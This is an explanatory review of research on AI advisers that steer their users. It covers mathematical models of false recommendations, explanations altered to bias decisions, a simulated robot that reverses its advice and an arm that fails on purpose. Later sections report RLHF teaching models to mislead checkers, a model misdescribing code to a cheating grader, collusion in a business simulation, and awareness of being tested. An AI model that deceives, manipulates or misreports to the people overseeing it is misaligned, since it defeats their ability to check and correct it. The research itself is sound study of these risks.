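None of these experiments tested an adviser with something to gain. Researchers planted most of the errors, and the rest came from a commercial product's mistakes or a formula's limits. Nobody chose the advice to change a particular expert's mind. To measure how much worse deliberate steering is than ordinary error, researchers would have to give the same experts both random mistakes and mistakes chosen to be persuasive, at the same error rate.

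## A decision aid that learns how its user reacts

In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) work out mathematically what an advisory system could achieve by tailoring its advice to its user. They start from evidence that good advice often goes unused. In some courts, for example, risk scores had little overall effect on judges' decisions. An owner frustrated by this could aim for particular final decisions instead of accurate recommendations. The system would learn how its user reacts and recommend whatever leads to the decision the owner wants. This system is hypothetical, but other researchers have tried similar methods on people.

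### The loan example

The model describes each case with three numbers between 0 and 1, plus some facts about the case:

- m is the ideal decision, as the system's owner sees it.
- n is the system's recommendation. An honest system sets n equal to m.
- x' is the set of facts that the user takes into account, which is only part of what the system knows.
- y is the user's final decision. It follows the user's decision rule, y = g(n, x').

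People tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. Xu and Dean imagine a loan manager with this habit, whose rule for a certain kind of applicant is

g(n) = √n / (√n + √(1 − n))

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The manager acts on the square root of the odds the system reports. Suppose an applicant has a 0.8 chance of repaying, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the system reports this honestly, the manager acts on odds of 2 to 1, or a chance of about 0.67. To make the manager act on 4 to 1, the system has to report 16 to 1, or a chance of about 0.94.

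The manager can still refuse the loan, and has no obvious reason to suspect that the 0.94 is false.

In a second example, a judge decides whether to release defendants before trial. Higher numbers favour the defendant, and the judge is more lenient to women than to men with the same recommendation. If a woman and a man should both get a decision of 0.4, the system has to report 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man. The two decisions are then equal, but the files contain very different scores for equally strong cases. A second judge without this bias who relied on those scores would treat the woman much worse than the man.

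### When the system has full control

Xu and Dean say the system has full control if, in every case, some recommendation leads the user to the ideal decision. This requires the ideal decision to be one the user would be willing to make in that case. The loan manager's rule rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so exactly one recommendation leads to each decision the owner might want.

A system cannot fully control a user who has a limit that no advice can shift, unless the system's owner has no wish to cross that limit. If a judge never gives a sentence above 0.6 for a certain charge, no recommendation will produce 0.8. But a judge who considers only harsh sentences for murder is still fully controllable by a system whose ideal sentence for murder is always harsh.

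General scepticism is a weaker defence than a firm limit. A manager might act on only the tenth root of the reported odds, so that a reported probability of 0.8 leads to a decision of about 0.53. In theory, the system could still get a decision of 0.8 by reporting odds of about a million to one. Those odds would look absurd for an ordinary applicant, so in practice the system's influence would depend on how much exaggeration the manager would believe.

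Under full control, the final decision always equals the system's estimate of the ideal decision. If that estimate is wrong, the final decision is wrong by the same amount, and the user doesn't catch the error despite still having a veto.

### Learning the rule from honest advice

To steer a user, the system must first learn the user's rule. It could experiment by adding random errors to its advice, but Xu and Dean prove that honest advice can be enough. In their main example, the system starts with the general form of the rule and needs two past cases that looked the same to the user but received different recommendations. Such pairs arise naturally because the system bases its advice on facts that the user doesn't consider. The facts the user does see must also vary enough to separate their effects.

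Suppose two applicants look alike to the loan manager. The system honestly reports 0.5 for one and 0.8 for the other, and the manager acts on 0.5 and 0.67. The reported odds rose from 1 to 4, but the odds the manager acted on rose only from 1 to 2, so the manager must be taking the square root of the reported odds. The manager also has no leaning for or against such applicants, because even odds stayed even in the first case. The system can now calculate that it must report 16/17 to make the manager act on 0.8.

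Real people are less consistent, so a real system would need many more than two cases. But an auditor who checked the advice from this period would find every number true. The risk comes from the record of the user's responses, which a later version of the system could use to steer the user.

### What happens when the user suspects steering

So far the user has followed a fixed rule. Xu and Dean next consider a user who can adapt, and who understands probabilities perfectly well but wants a more favourable decision than the owner does. They first let the two sides take turns. The table shows one case, in which the owner's ideal decision is 0.5 and the user wants to double the odds.

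| Round | Who adjusts | System reports | User decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nobody (honest advice) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | System | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | User | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | System | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | User | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 6 | System | 0.11 | 0.50 |

By round 20 the system would report about 0.001 for this case. Reports for almost all cases end up so close to zero that the user can no longer learn much from them. Here the system and the user each react only to the previous round. A system that planned around the user's trust over time might behave differently.

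If both sides anticipate each other from the start, the situation becomes what economists call a cheap-talk game. In such a game, messages cost nothing to send, commit nobody to anything and can't be verified. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an adviser whose aims differ from the listener's will in effect reveal only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, later repaired the proof and confirmed the theorem.)

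Exact advice fails because a user who could work out the true value would act on their own preference, which would give the system a reason to distort its reports. Intervals avoid this problem if their boundaries are placed correctly. At each boundary, the decisions that follow from the lower and upper intervals must be equally far from what the owner wants. The system then gains nothing by naming the wrong interval.

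Mark Dean's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2017) work through a standard example. The true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The system wants the decision to match the true value, while the user wants it to exceed the true value by a fixed amount b. If b is 0.05, the most informative arrangement divides the range into three intervals, with boundaries at about 0.53 and 0.87. A user who learns that the value is in the middle interval takes its midpoint, 0.70, adds 0.05 and decides on 0.75.

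More disagreement means fewer intervals. (Xu and Dean reverse this at one point, but explain it correctly.) Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, gives the user's average squared error with N intervals as 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The last column below is the square root of this error, which measures how far the user's decision typically is from the one they would have made if they had known the true value.

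| Disagreement (b) | Most intervals possible | User's typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.29 |

These are the best outcomes for a single message that arrives intact. A worse outcome is always possible, in which the advice is meaningless and the user ignores it. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found in *Noisy talk* that a small amount of random error in the messages can improve the result for almost any level of disagreement.

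The owner loses too. With b at 0.05, honest advice would leave every decision 0.05 above the owner's ideal, an average squared error of 0.0025. With three intervals, that error is about 0.018, roughly seven times as large. An owner who expects suspicion would therefore do better to prove that the advice is honest, such as through an outside audit. But an owner who expects no suspicion can have full control and no error, so the outcome depends heavily on whether users find out. Xu and Dean do not model how users would find out.

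Suspicion may also protect users less than the interval result suggests. Chung and Harbaugh found in a laboratory experiment that people only partly discounted biased recommendations, and that revealing the adviser's incentives improved communication but did not ensure unbiased advice. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, study decisions with many possible actions and many unknowns, and find an equilibrium in which the adviser gets exactly the outcome it would have chosen with full authority. Choosing a treatment for a patient is probably closer to that setting than to a choice along a single scale, so a doctor who knows that an adviser has its own aims might still follow its advice.

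### Experiments with altered explanations

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested a related method on people. They kept the AI's prediction the same but altered its explanation, a set of scores for how much each feature of the case contributed to the prediction. Each participant did one of four tasks: guess whether someone earned more than $50,000, predict whether a defendant would reoffend, spot biased text, or spot toxic text.

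The researchers recorded the decisions of 272 online participants and trained a small neural network to predict them, with 65% to 79% accuracy. They then calculated the explanation most likely to produce the decision they wanted, as long as its scores still supported the AI's prediction. They did not need access to the AI model.

In one test, the explanations were altered to make people's decisions unfair, for example by pushing them to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Another 310 people saw these explanations, while comparison groups saw the output of two standard explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. In the income and reoffending tasks, the altered explanations significantly widened the gap between the groups being judged in false positives, such as wrong predictions that someone would reoffend. In the biased-text task, they widened the gap in false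 negatives. The evidence for toxic text was weaker.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. The survey covered general impressions, so some people may still have noticed something odd. The participants were online workers making 15 quick decisions, and experts might have resisted better. But the method worked with a fairly crude model of behaviour, and a log would have shown the same AI predictions for everyone. Li and Yin conclude that companies need to secure records of how people respond to AI, because anyone with those records can build such a model.

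In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a language model to help people judge whether a person or an AI had written a short post. People saw hints beginning "Look for..." but no verdict. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, trained a simulator to predict such decisions, and then rewarded the language model for hints that the simulator predicted would lead to correct answers.

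In a randomised experiment with 1,277 people, those who saw these hints were right an estimated 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for those who saw only the text. The figure with hints was only 55.2% when the researchers trained the simulator on decisions made by a language model playing the part of a human, instead of on records of real human decisions.

A hint can make a post look artificial by pointing to its "neatly balanced emotional contrasts", or make the same post look human by pointing to its informal words. On posts written by AI, 81.4% of the trained model's hints pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method. The hints therefore seem to have conveyed the model's view without stating it, which is relevant to the veto. A reward for wrong answers might have trained the model to mislead people in the same way, but Shu and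 colleagues did not test this.

They did not measure whether readers trusted the hints either. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that over 200 participants trusted misleading explanations for wrong answers almost as much as honest explanations.

### Whether steering can be justified

The loan example also supports steering. The manager misreads probabilities, and the false 0.94 leads to the decision that an accurate reading of 0.8 would have produced. Steering leads the judge who favours women to treat two equal defendants the same way. When Li and Yin altered explanations to promote better decisions, accuracy rose in three of the four tasks.

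*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) comes closest to testing the loan example. The researchers used a model of how people respond to advice to work out how much to overstate an AI's confidence. Participants answered questions such as which city a photograph showed, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answers. Overstating the confidence improved final accuracy on nearly all four tasks. In a UK follow-up with two of the tasks, it improved accuracy by 5.2 percentage points.

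This worked largely because the advice was more accurate than the participants. On the two tasks used in the UK, the advice was right about 90% of the time, while people in an earlier round were right 64% and 71% of the time on their own. Exaggeration makes people more likely to follow advice, which helps on average if the advice is usually right, but it also makes the errors more persuasive. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead users, and say the method is not suitable for practical use.

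Xu and Dean themselves raise the main objection, which they call "accountability laundering". Users of such a system still appear to have the final say and are held accountable, while the designer achieves its goals without any accountability. A manager who approves a bad loan because of a false 0.94 has a good excuse, but the file will show only the manager's approval.

The mathematics also works for whatever decision the owner defines as ideal. The same method that corrects a manager's prejudice would let a bank push through loans that a careful manager considers unsafe. Someone would have to check the owner's goal, and the manager can't do this without knowing that the bank has one.

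The defence is strongest when the manager has made a mistake that they would want to correct, but even then the system could report its actual estimate of 0.8 and add that the manager tends to underrate such chances. This might change fewer decisions than a false number, but the manager would still be able to judge the advice. If the manager disagrees with the bank about which loans to make, secretly steering them overrides their judgment, and the bank could change its lending rules instead.

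Cowgill and Stevenson (2020), in *Algorithmic Social Engineering*, add the practical objection that predictions altered to express a policy contain less information, so decision-makers may start to ignore them. Cowgill and Stevenson recommend keeping predictions separate from preferences, which still allows for correcting predictions that are themselves biased. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, a score based on arrests will overstate that group's risk. In their *Online Appendix to Algorithmic Social Engineering*, they note that correcting such a score could help decision-makers whatever their preferences.

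### A user who knows something the system doesn't

Xu and Dean assume that the system knows the ideal decision exactly and that the user has no private information. They present their results as a limit on what is possible under perfect conditions, and name private information as an important direction for future work. The second assumption matters a great deal for a veto, because one main reason to give a person the final say is that they may know something the system doesn't.

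Suppose the loan manager hears that the largest employer in one town is about to close, and becomes more cautious about applicants from there. The system has no data about the closure and records only that the manager's decisions for these applicants are lower than its reports would normally lead to. If it treats the difference as bias, it will raise its reports until the manager's caution has no effect. The manager would have been right to be cautious, and the system would have cancelled out the independent information that made the manager's check worthwhile.

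*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) deals with users who have private information and may also have different preferences from the designer. It suggests giving no recommendation in cases where the user is likely to know better, so that the user has to make an active decision. The loan manager, for example, would see no score for applicants from the town with the closing employer. The designer would have to know in advance which kinds of cases these are.

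## A simulated scouting robot that gave the opposite of its real advice

Xu and Dean's system works out one recommendation at a time for a user whose habits are already known. An adviser that works with the same person for hours can also plan ahead, because each piece of advice affects how much the person trusts the next one. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that planned this way. Under one assumption about how people treat advice they distrust, the robot's best plan was to give a distrustful partner the opposite of its real advice. The study used a formula in place of a human partner.

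### The mission and the trust model

A person and a robot search 15 sites in a town for threats. Before they start, both receive a rough intelligence estimate of the danger at each site. The robot enters each site first, scans it for a more accurate estimate, and recommends that the person either wear heavy protective gear or go in without it. The gear prevents almost all injury but adds a lot of time to the search. The person makes the final choice, goes in and finds out whether there was a threat.

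The robot's reward depends only on the person's injuries and the team's time, so its objective matches the person's. Nobody profits from its bad advice, unlike the opioid alert, which Purdue profited from.

The trust model comes from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020). It treats trust as a random quantity between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. Here, α is a running total of good experiences with the robot, β is a running total of bad ones, and expected trust is α/(α + β). (The 2021 paper swaps the two labels at one point, but a larger α means higher trust.) In the simulation, a success adds 10 to α and a failure adds 20 to β. A recommendation succeeds if it matched what was in the site, whether or not the person followed it.

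| Starting point | Trust | After one success | After one failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 50, β = 100 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| α = 100, β = 50 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The double weight on failures matters most when trust is high, since one failure then undoes nearly four successes. As the totals grow, each new experience changes trust less, and trust settles at a level that depends on how often the robot is right. With these weights, a robot that is right 80% of the time ends up with trust of about two-thirds.

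This part of the simulation has some support from human data. Guo and Yang fitted the model to trust ratings that 39 people gave simulated surveillance drones after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072.

Guo and colleagues tried two rules for how trust affects behaviour in the simulation. In both, the person follows the robot's recommendation with a probability equal to their trust. Under the "disuse" rule, a person who doesn't follow it ignores the robot and goes by the intelligence estimate. Under the "reverse psychology" rule, they do the opposite of what the robot recommended.

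### One site, step by step

Guo and colleagues give each outcome a cost in injury and a cost in time, and count time at one-fifth of its listed value. The combined costs are:

| | Gear | No gear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Suppose the scan indicates a 0.9 chance of a threat. The average loss is then 0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 50 = 59.9 with gear and 99.6 without it, so the honest recommendation is to wear the gear.

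Suppose trust is one-third and the person does the opposite of advice they reject. If the robot recommends gear, the person wears it one time in three, and the average cost is about 86.4. Recommending no gear leads the person to wear it two times in three, which lowers the average cost to about 73.1.

The person rejects the false advice two times out of three, and the robot's plan depends on those rejections. An auditor who counted them would find many, and might conclude that the check was working well.

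Under the tests for manipulation, the robot has an incentive to change what the person does, and it chooses its advice to do so. The method is also covert, since it would fail if the person knew about it and still wanted to do the opposite of the robot's real advice. Harm is doubtful, because the person is better protected at this site than they would be with honest advice. The false advice came from optimising a reward based only on injury and time, using a model of how the person reacts, and not from deliberate design or a malfunction.

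### Why planning ahead drives trust down

If a person follows the robot's advice when they trust it and does the opposite when they don't, honest advice leads to the right action with a probability equal to their trust, and reversed advice with a probability of one minus their trust. Trust of 0.1 is therefore as useful to the robot as trust of 0.9, because the robot can reverse its advice. Trust of 0.5 is the least useful, because the person is equally likely to take either action whatever the robot recommends.

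A robot that plans several sites ahead therefore tries to move trust away from the middle. If trust is already low, it is easier to lower than to raise, and the robot can lower it by giving reversed advice. At the site above, the robot recommends no gear, and there is a 90% chance that the person then finds a threat. If they do, trust falls from 0.33 to 0.29, which makes the next reversal slightly more reliable, and the process can repeat.

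When trust is near one-half, a failure changes it more than a success does, so trust reaches a low level faster than a high one. The robot therefore starts reversing its advice while trust is still slightly above one-half. At the last site, it has nothing left to plan for, so it switches at exactly one-half.

In simulated missions with accurate sensing, the team did better when trust started at one-third than when it started at two-thirds, with average scores of -768 and -798. Scores are negative because they add up penalties. Guo and colleagues warn that the strategy could backfire over a longer period because the person might stop using the robot.

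### A person who falls back on their own judgment

The reversal disappears in the disuse version. Suppose the intelligence estimate for the same site is 0.7, so that a person who ignores the robot wears gear 70% of the time. With trust at one-third, the person wears gear 80% of the time under honest advice, at an average cost of 67.8, and only 47% of the time under reversed advice, at a cost of 81.1. Advice has no effect when the person ignores it, so false advice can do damage only when the person believes it.

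High trust is also useful in this version because the robot's scan is more accurate than the intelligence estimate and the robot's planner treats the scan as the better source. When Guo and colleagues made the planner treat the intelligence estimate as correct instead, it assigned a higher value to low trust than to high trust.

The simulated person has an independent intelligence estimate in both versions but uses it only in the disuse version. There, refusing the robot's advice sends the person back to their own evidence, which removes the robot's incentive to mislead. A person who automatically refuses advice is as easy to steer as one who automatically accepts it.

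### Rewarding the robot for trust

Guo and colleagues' remedy is a trust-seeking reward, a bonus the robot earns whenever its recommendation matches what the site contains. By their formula, the bonus shrinks from about 30 points at the first site to 6 at the fifth and less than 0.1 at the fifteenth. Early in the mission, it can outweigh the 13 points that reversed advice saved in the example.

The table gives average results over 10,000 simulated missions when trust starts at one-third and the robot's sensing is accurate.

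| What the robot plans for | Score if the person does the opposite | Score if the person uses their own judgment | Final trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person who does the opposite, no bonus | -768 | -809 | 0.22 |
| A person who does the opposite, with bonus | -833 | -763 | 0.35 |
| A person who uses their own judgment, no bonus | -878 | -711 | 0.48 |

If the person really does the opposite, the bonus raises final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but worsens the score by about 8%, from -768 to -833. That is a fairly large loss, given that trust ends roughly where it began. When trust starts at two-thirds, the bonus lowers the score by only about 3 points, because the robot had little reason to reverse its advice even without the bonus.

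The bonus raises the score instead of lowering it if the robot has misjudged the person. With someone who uses their own judgment, the score improves from -809 to -763. A designer who doesn't know how people react has good reason to include the bonus. Finding out is better still, because a robot that correctly models such a person scores -711 without it.

The bonus also fails to stop the robot from giving a distrustful partner reversed advice at the last site, because by then the bonus is almost worthless and there are no later sites where higher trust would help the robot.

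In *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) replace this hand-picked bonus with one that lets the designer cap the loss in mission performance. The robot gains points when a measure of trust rises, under a rule that makes most of the gains and losses cancel out over the mission, leaving only the difference between the start and the end. With a cap of zero, the simulated robot reversed its advice as before. With a cap of 30 points it was honest in more situations, and with 300 it was honest in most. The designer still has to decide how much performance to give up for honest advice.

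Both bonuses depend on the person learning the truth at every site. Where people can't check the advice, a reward for being trusted would favour advice that merely looks right. This is a known risk of training language models on human approval.

### Whether people do the opposite

Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between people, but their simulation can't show that anyone treats a robot this way. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, gave 45 people a similar mission with 100 sites, advised by a drone. The drone's planning assumed that people who distrusted it would do the opposite of what it recommended, and its reward included a bonus for trust. The study measured how trust changed, but not whether distrustful people did the opposite. Some participants had fairly high and predictable trust,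 some had trust that swung up and down, and some distrusted the drone throughout.

The same group then dropped the assumption in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), which models a person who usually picks the action that seems better to them when they ignore the advice. This removes the incentive to manipulate as long as the robot and the person have the same priorities. The screen also showed the threat level from a drone's scan separately from the recommendation, so people had a basis for their own judgment. The 12 student participants trusted the adviser most when it learned how they weighed safety against time and adopted the same weights. According to simulations in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), a mismatch in these weights matters mainly when threats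 are common.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how people treat a bad adviser. In its first experiment, 123 students discussed five two-choice reasoning questions with a language model and learned the right answer after each. For some students, the model argued for the wrong answer on the first four questions. On the fifth, it argued against whatever the student had first answered.

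On the fifth question, the model that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of students to switch answers, compared with 95% for a model that had always been right. Students who had learned to do the opposite of its advice would have kept their original answers. They were unsure about this question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. On the fourth question, where students were much more confident, the always-wrong model persuaded them in 35% of disagreements. People evidently grew more sceptical, but they did not reliably do the opposite of what the model advised. They might learn more over fifteen sites than they did over four questions.

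In a second experiment, participants did not see the correct answers, and the model's track record no longer affected how persuasive it was. A robot's deliberate errors could therefore lower trust only if people saw the results.

Jones and colleagues also asked the students why the model had been wrong. Those with the always-wrong model rated accidental error and deliberate deception about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. A person who kept receiving reversed advice might be just as unsure whether the robot was deceiving them or had a broken sensor.

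### Planning with trust around real people

Other robots that plan around trust have worked with people, though none of them reversed its advice. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues had a robot arm clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The person could let the arm pick up each object or, in effect, veto it by stepping in and doing it themselves. Chen and colleagues had first learned from 222 online participants how the robot's successes and failures changed trust, and how trust affected the decision to step in.

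A planner with this model started with the bottles, where a mistake would do no harm, and left the glass until last. A robot that ignored trust went for the glass first. The planned order reduced interventions on the glass by 31% among 201 people watching videos online and by 71% among 20 people working with a real robot arm. Average trust developed similarly in both groups, so the order of the objects seems to have mattered more than any overall rise in trust.

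The robot in these tests never failed, so the interventions it avoided were unnecessary. But people intervened less because they had seen it handle bottles, which is weak evidence that it could handle a glass. Handling the bottles first would also discourage people from stopping a robot that was likely to drop the glass.

Chen and colleagues computed what their planner would do if the robot had a 90% chance of failing with the glass and could fail on purpose. The robot tried the can first to see whether the person would step in. If the person did not, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that they would trust it less and take over the glass. It averaged a score of -1.36, compared with -1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust. They ran this only on the learned model, not with people.

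The arm's deliberate failures make human checking more effective, but they do it by deception. A warning that the arm often drops glasses would have been simpler, but the arm couldn't speak. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a more open approach, in which an AI assistant responds to high trust by showing the user why its prediction might be wrong.

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies people who don't know the robot's objective. In its main example, a robot and a person set a table, and each gets more reward when the other carries the plates. The robot can easily carry two but brings only one. A trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two more. In one version, a person who considers that the robot might be misleading them carries nothing, and the robot brings four. Compared with that outcome, trust cuts the person's reward from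 4 to 2 and raises the robot's from 2.4 to 2.8.

The researchers also tested the idea on ten people who shared control of a simulated pendulum with a robot. When the robot pushed the pendulum off balance at the start, people took over more of the work. They wrongly concluded that keeping the pendulum upright wasn't the robot's goal, but felt they understood its goal about as well as they understood the goal of a robot that simply helped. The researchers wanted to keep people involved, which is useful in settings such as rehabilitation, where too much help is a problem.

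More recent work mostly concerns driving. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) keeps trust fixed in its simulations and leaves trust that changes over time, and tests with people, for future work. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, tested people over repeated encounters. Thirty people in a driving simulator each had an automated car try to merge into their lane 60 times, 20 with each of three controllers. One controller was predictable and accommodating, one was deliberately unpredictable so that drivers would stay cautious and give way, and one switched between the two.

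Drivers learned to take advantage of the predictable car and increasingly blocked it. The switching car got them to give way about as well as the unpredictable one. On a seven-point scale, median trust was 5 for the predictable car, 3 for the switching car and 2 for the unpredictable one. These cars influenced drivers by how they moved and gave no advice. They still show that a planner can shape what real people expect of it over many encounters, but that people trust it less than a predictable one.

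## Language models trained on the approval of the people who check them

The robots that planned around trust used formulas that researchers had fitted to people's behaviour. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can learn what people will accept in a less direct way. Developers train it partly on people's ratings of its answers, so when a rater approves a wrong answer, the training encourages more answers like it.

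Recent models give false accounts of their own work less often than their predecessors did, but these accounts can still mislead the people who check them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating on programming tasks. At first the model seemed almost completely honest. An automated grader had marked some of its solutions as cheating, but the model's descriptions of them made the grader seem wrong. A closer look showed that the code used different numbers from those the model had described, and that the difference mattered. The work took only a couple of days, is tentative, and doesn't show that training on ratings caused the false descriptions.

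### How training can favour answers that look right

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People rate a model's answers, or choose the better of two.
2. Developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking people about every answer would cost too much.
3. The language model writes many new answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds that the reward model scores highly.

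*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the correctness that developers want from the approval that people give under time pressure. Training uses a reward model's predictions of that approval, so people's mistakes affect what the language model learns. If raters score confident-sounding answers too generously, the reward model will predict high scores for them, and the language model will learn to sound confident.

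A model can raise its score by being right more often or by seeming right more often, and the score alone can't be used to tell which happened. Giving the correct answer is the simplest way to seem right on an easy question. On a hard question, the model may be unable to find the correct answer but can still learn to argue better for a wrong one.

The incentive is stronger when raters can't see the facts. Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and fails. If it admits this, 20% of users approve of its reply. If it claims success, 90% approve when they can't see that the booking failed, and none approve when they can.

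| Users who can see that the booking failed | Approval for claiming success | Approval for admitting failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90% | 20% |
| 50% | 45% | 20% |
| 78% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 9% | 20% |

The false claim earns more approval than honesty until about 78% of users can see the failure. When half of them can see it, lying still earns more than twice as much approval, so occasional checks may not be enough to change what the model learns. An operator who relies on an adviser for most information is in a situation close to the one in the top row.

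### What tests of current models show

Anthropic searched its training records for cases in which a model's final report contradicted what the model had done. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that this happened in 0.18% of training episodes. The rate for the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks was 0.59%. Other recent models had rates between 0.16% and 0.30%, so most of the improvement came before this release. The search counted only clear contradictions, so it would have missed reports that were accurate but selective.

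In about 4,100 simulated sessions, Mythos 5.1 also flattered users less than earlier models did and made fewer false claims to have finished a task. But when instructed to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often than other recent models if it judged the harm to be low. The business that deploys a model usually writes its instructions, so an owner of an advisory system who wants to steer its operators may not need to retrain the model.

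OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also reported improvements, though it has revised its figures more than once. Fortune (2026) compared archived versions of the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that on launch day OpenAI revised the model's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes things up, from 4.2% to 2%. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates, and it later changed them again. Sol's rate is about three times Astra's in the earlier version and nearly five times in the revised one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

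Models can also recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a newer model. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so the audit may make the model look more honest than it is in ordinary use.

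*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a business simulation in which Claude Fable 5 lied and colluded on prices but refused to commit insurance fraud. The evaluators suggest that what the model refuses to do may depend on how easy the behaviour is to detect rather than how harmful it is. They call this reading speculative and caution against concluding much from one test. Training on ratings could produce such a pattern, since raters can penalise only what they notice.

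Some studies measure manipulation directly by giving a model a hidden goal and testing whether the model changes people's decisions. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then chatted with the model or read cards that favoured one side, and then gave their view again. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics on some participants; for others, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive.

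In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when it had been told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had been given only the goal. Both versions changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On supplements, the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than either the other version or the cards. How often the model used manipulative cues therefore did not reliably predict how much it influenced people.

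Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. They did not look for omitted evidence, although in earlier experiments a missing warning was enough to mislead medical students and mammogram readers. They also gave the model its hidden goal, so the study measures what a model can do with such a goal, not whether training would produce one.

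Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards could run an influence campaign. It called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

### Two experiments that linked misleading answers to training

The clearest evidence that training on approval can cause misleading answers comes from two 2024 studies of small, now very outdated models. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote short programs.

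For the passages, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on general chatbot ratings. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for those. People in a pilot study checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the results. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments, and nobody knew which version of the model they were judging.

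| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Passages, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

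Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly improved. With the first reward model, readers made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

The people checking the answers paid at least as much attention as before. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. But the answers had become harder to check. On the passages, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, and its faulty programs could pass all of those tests.

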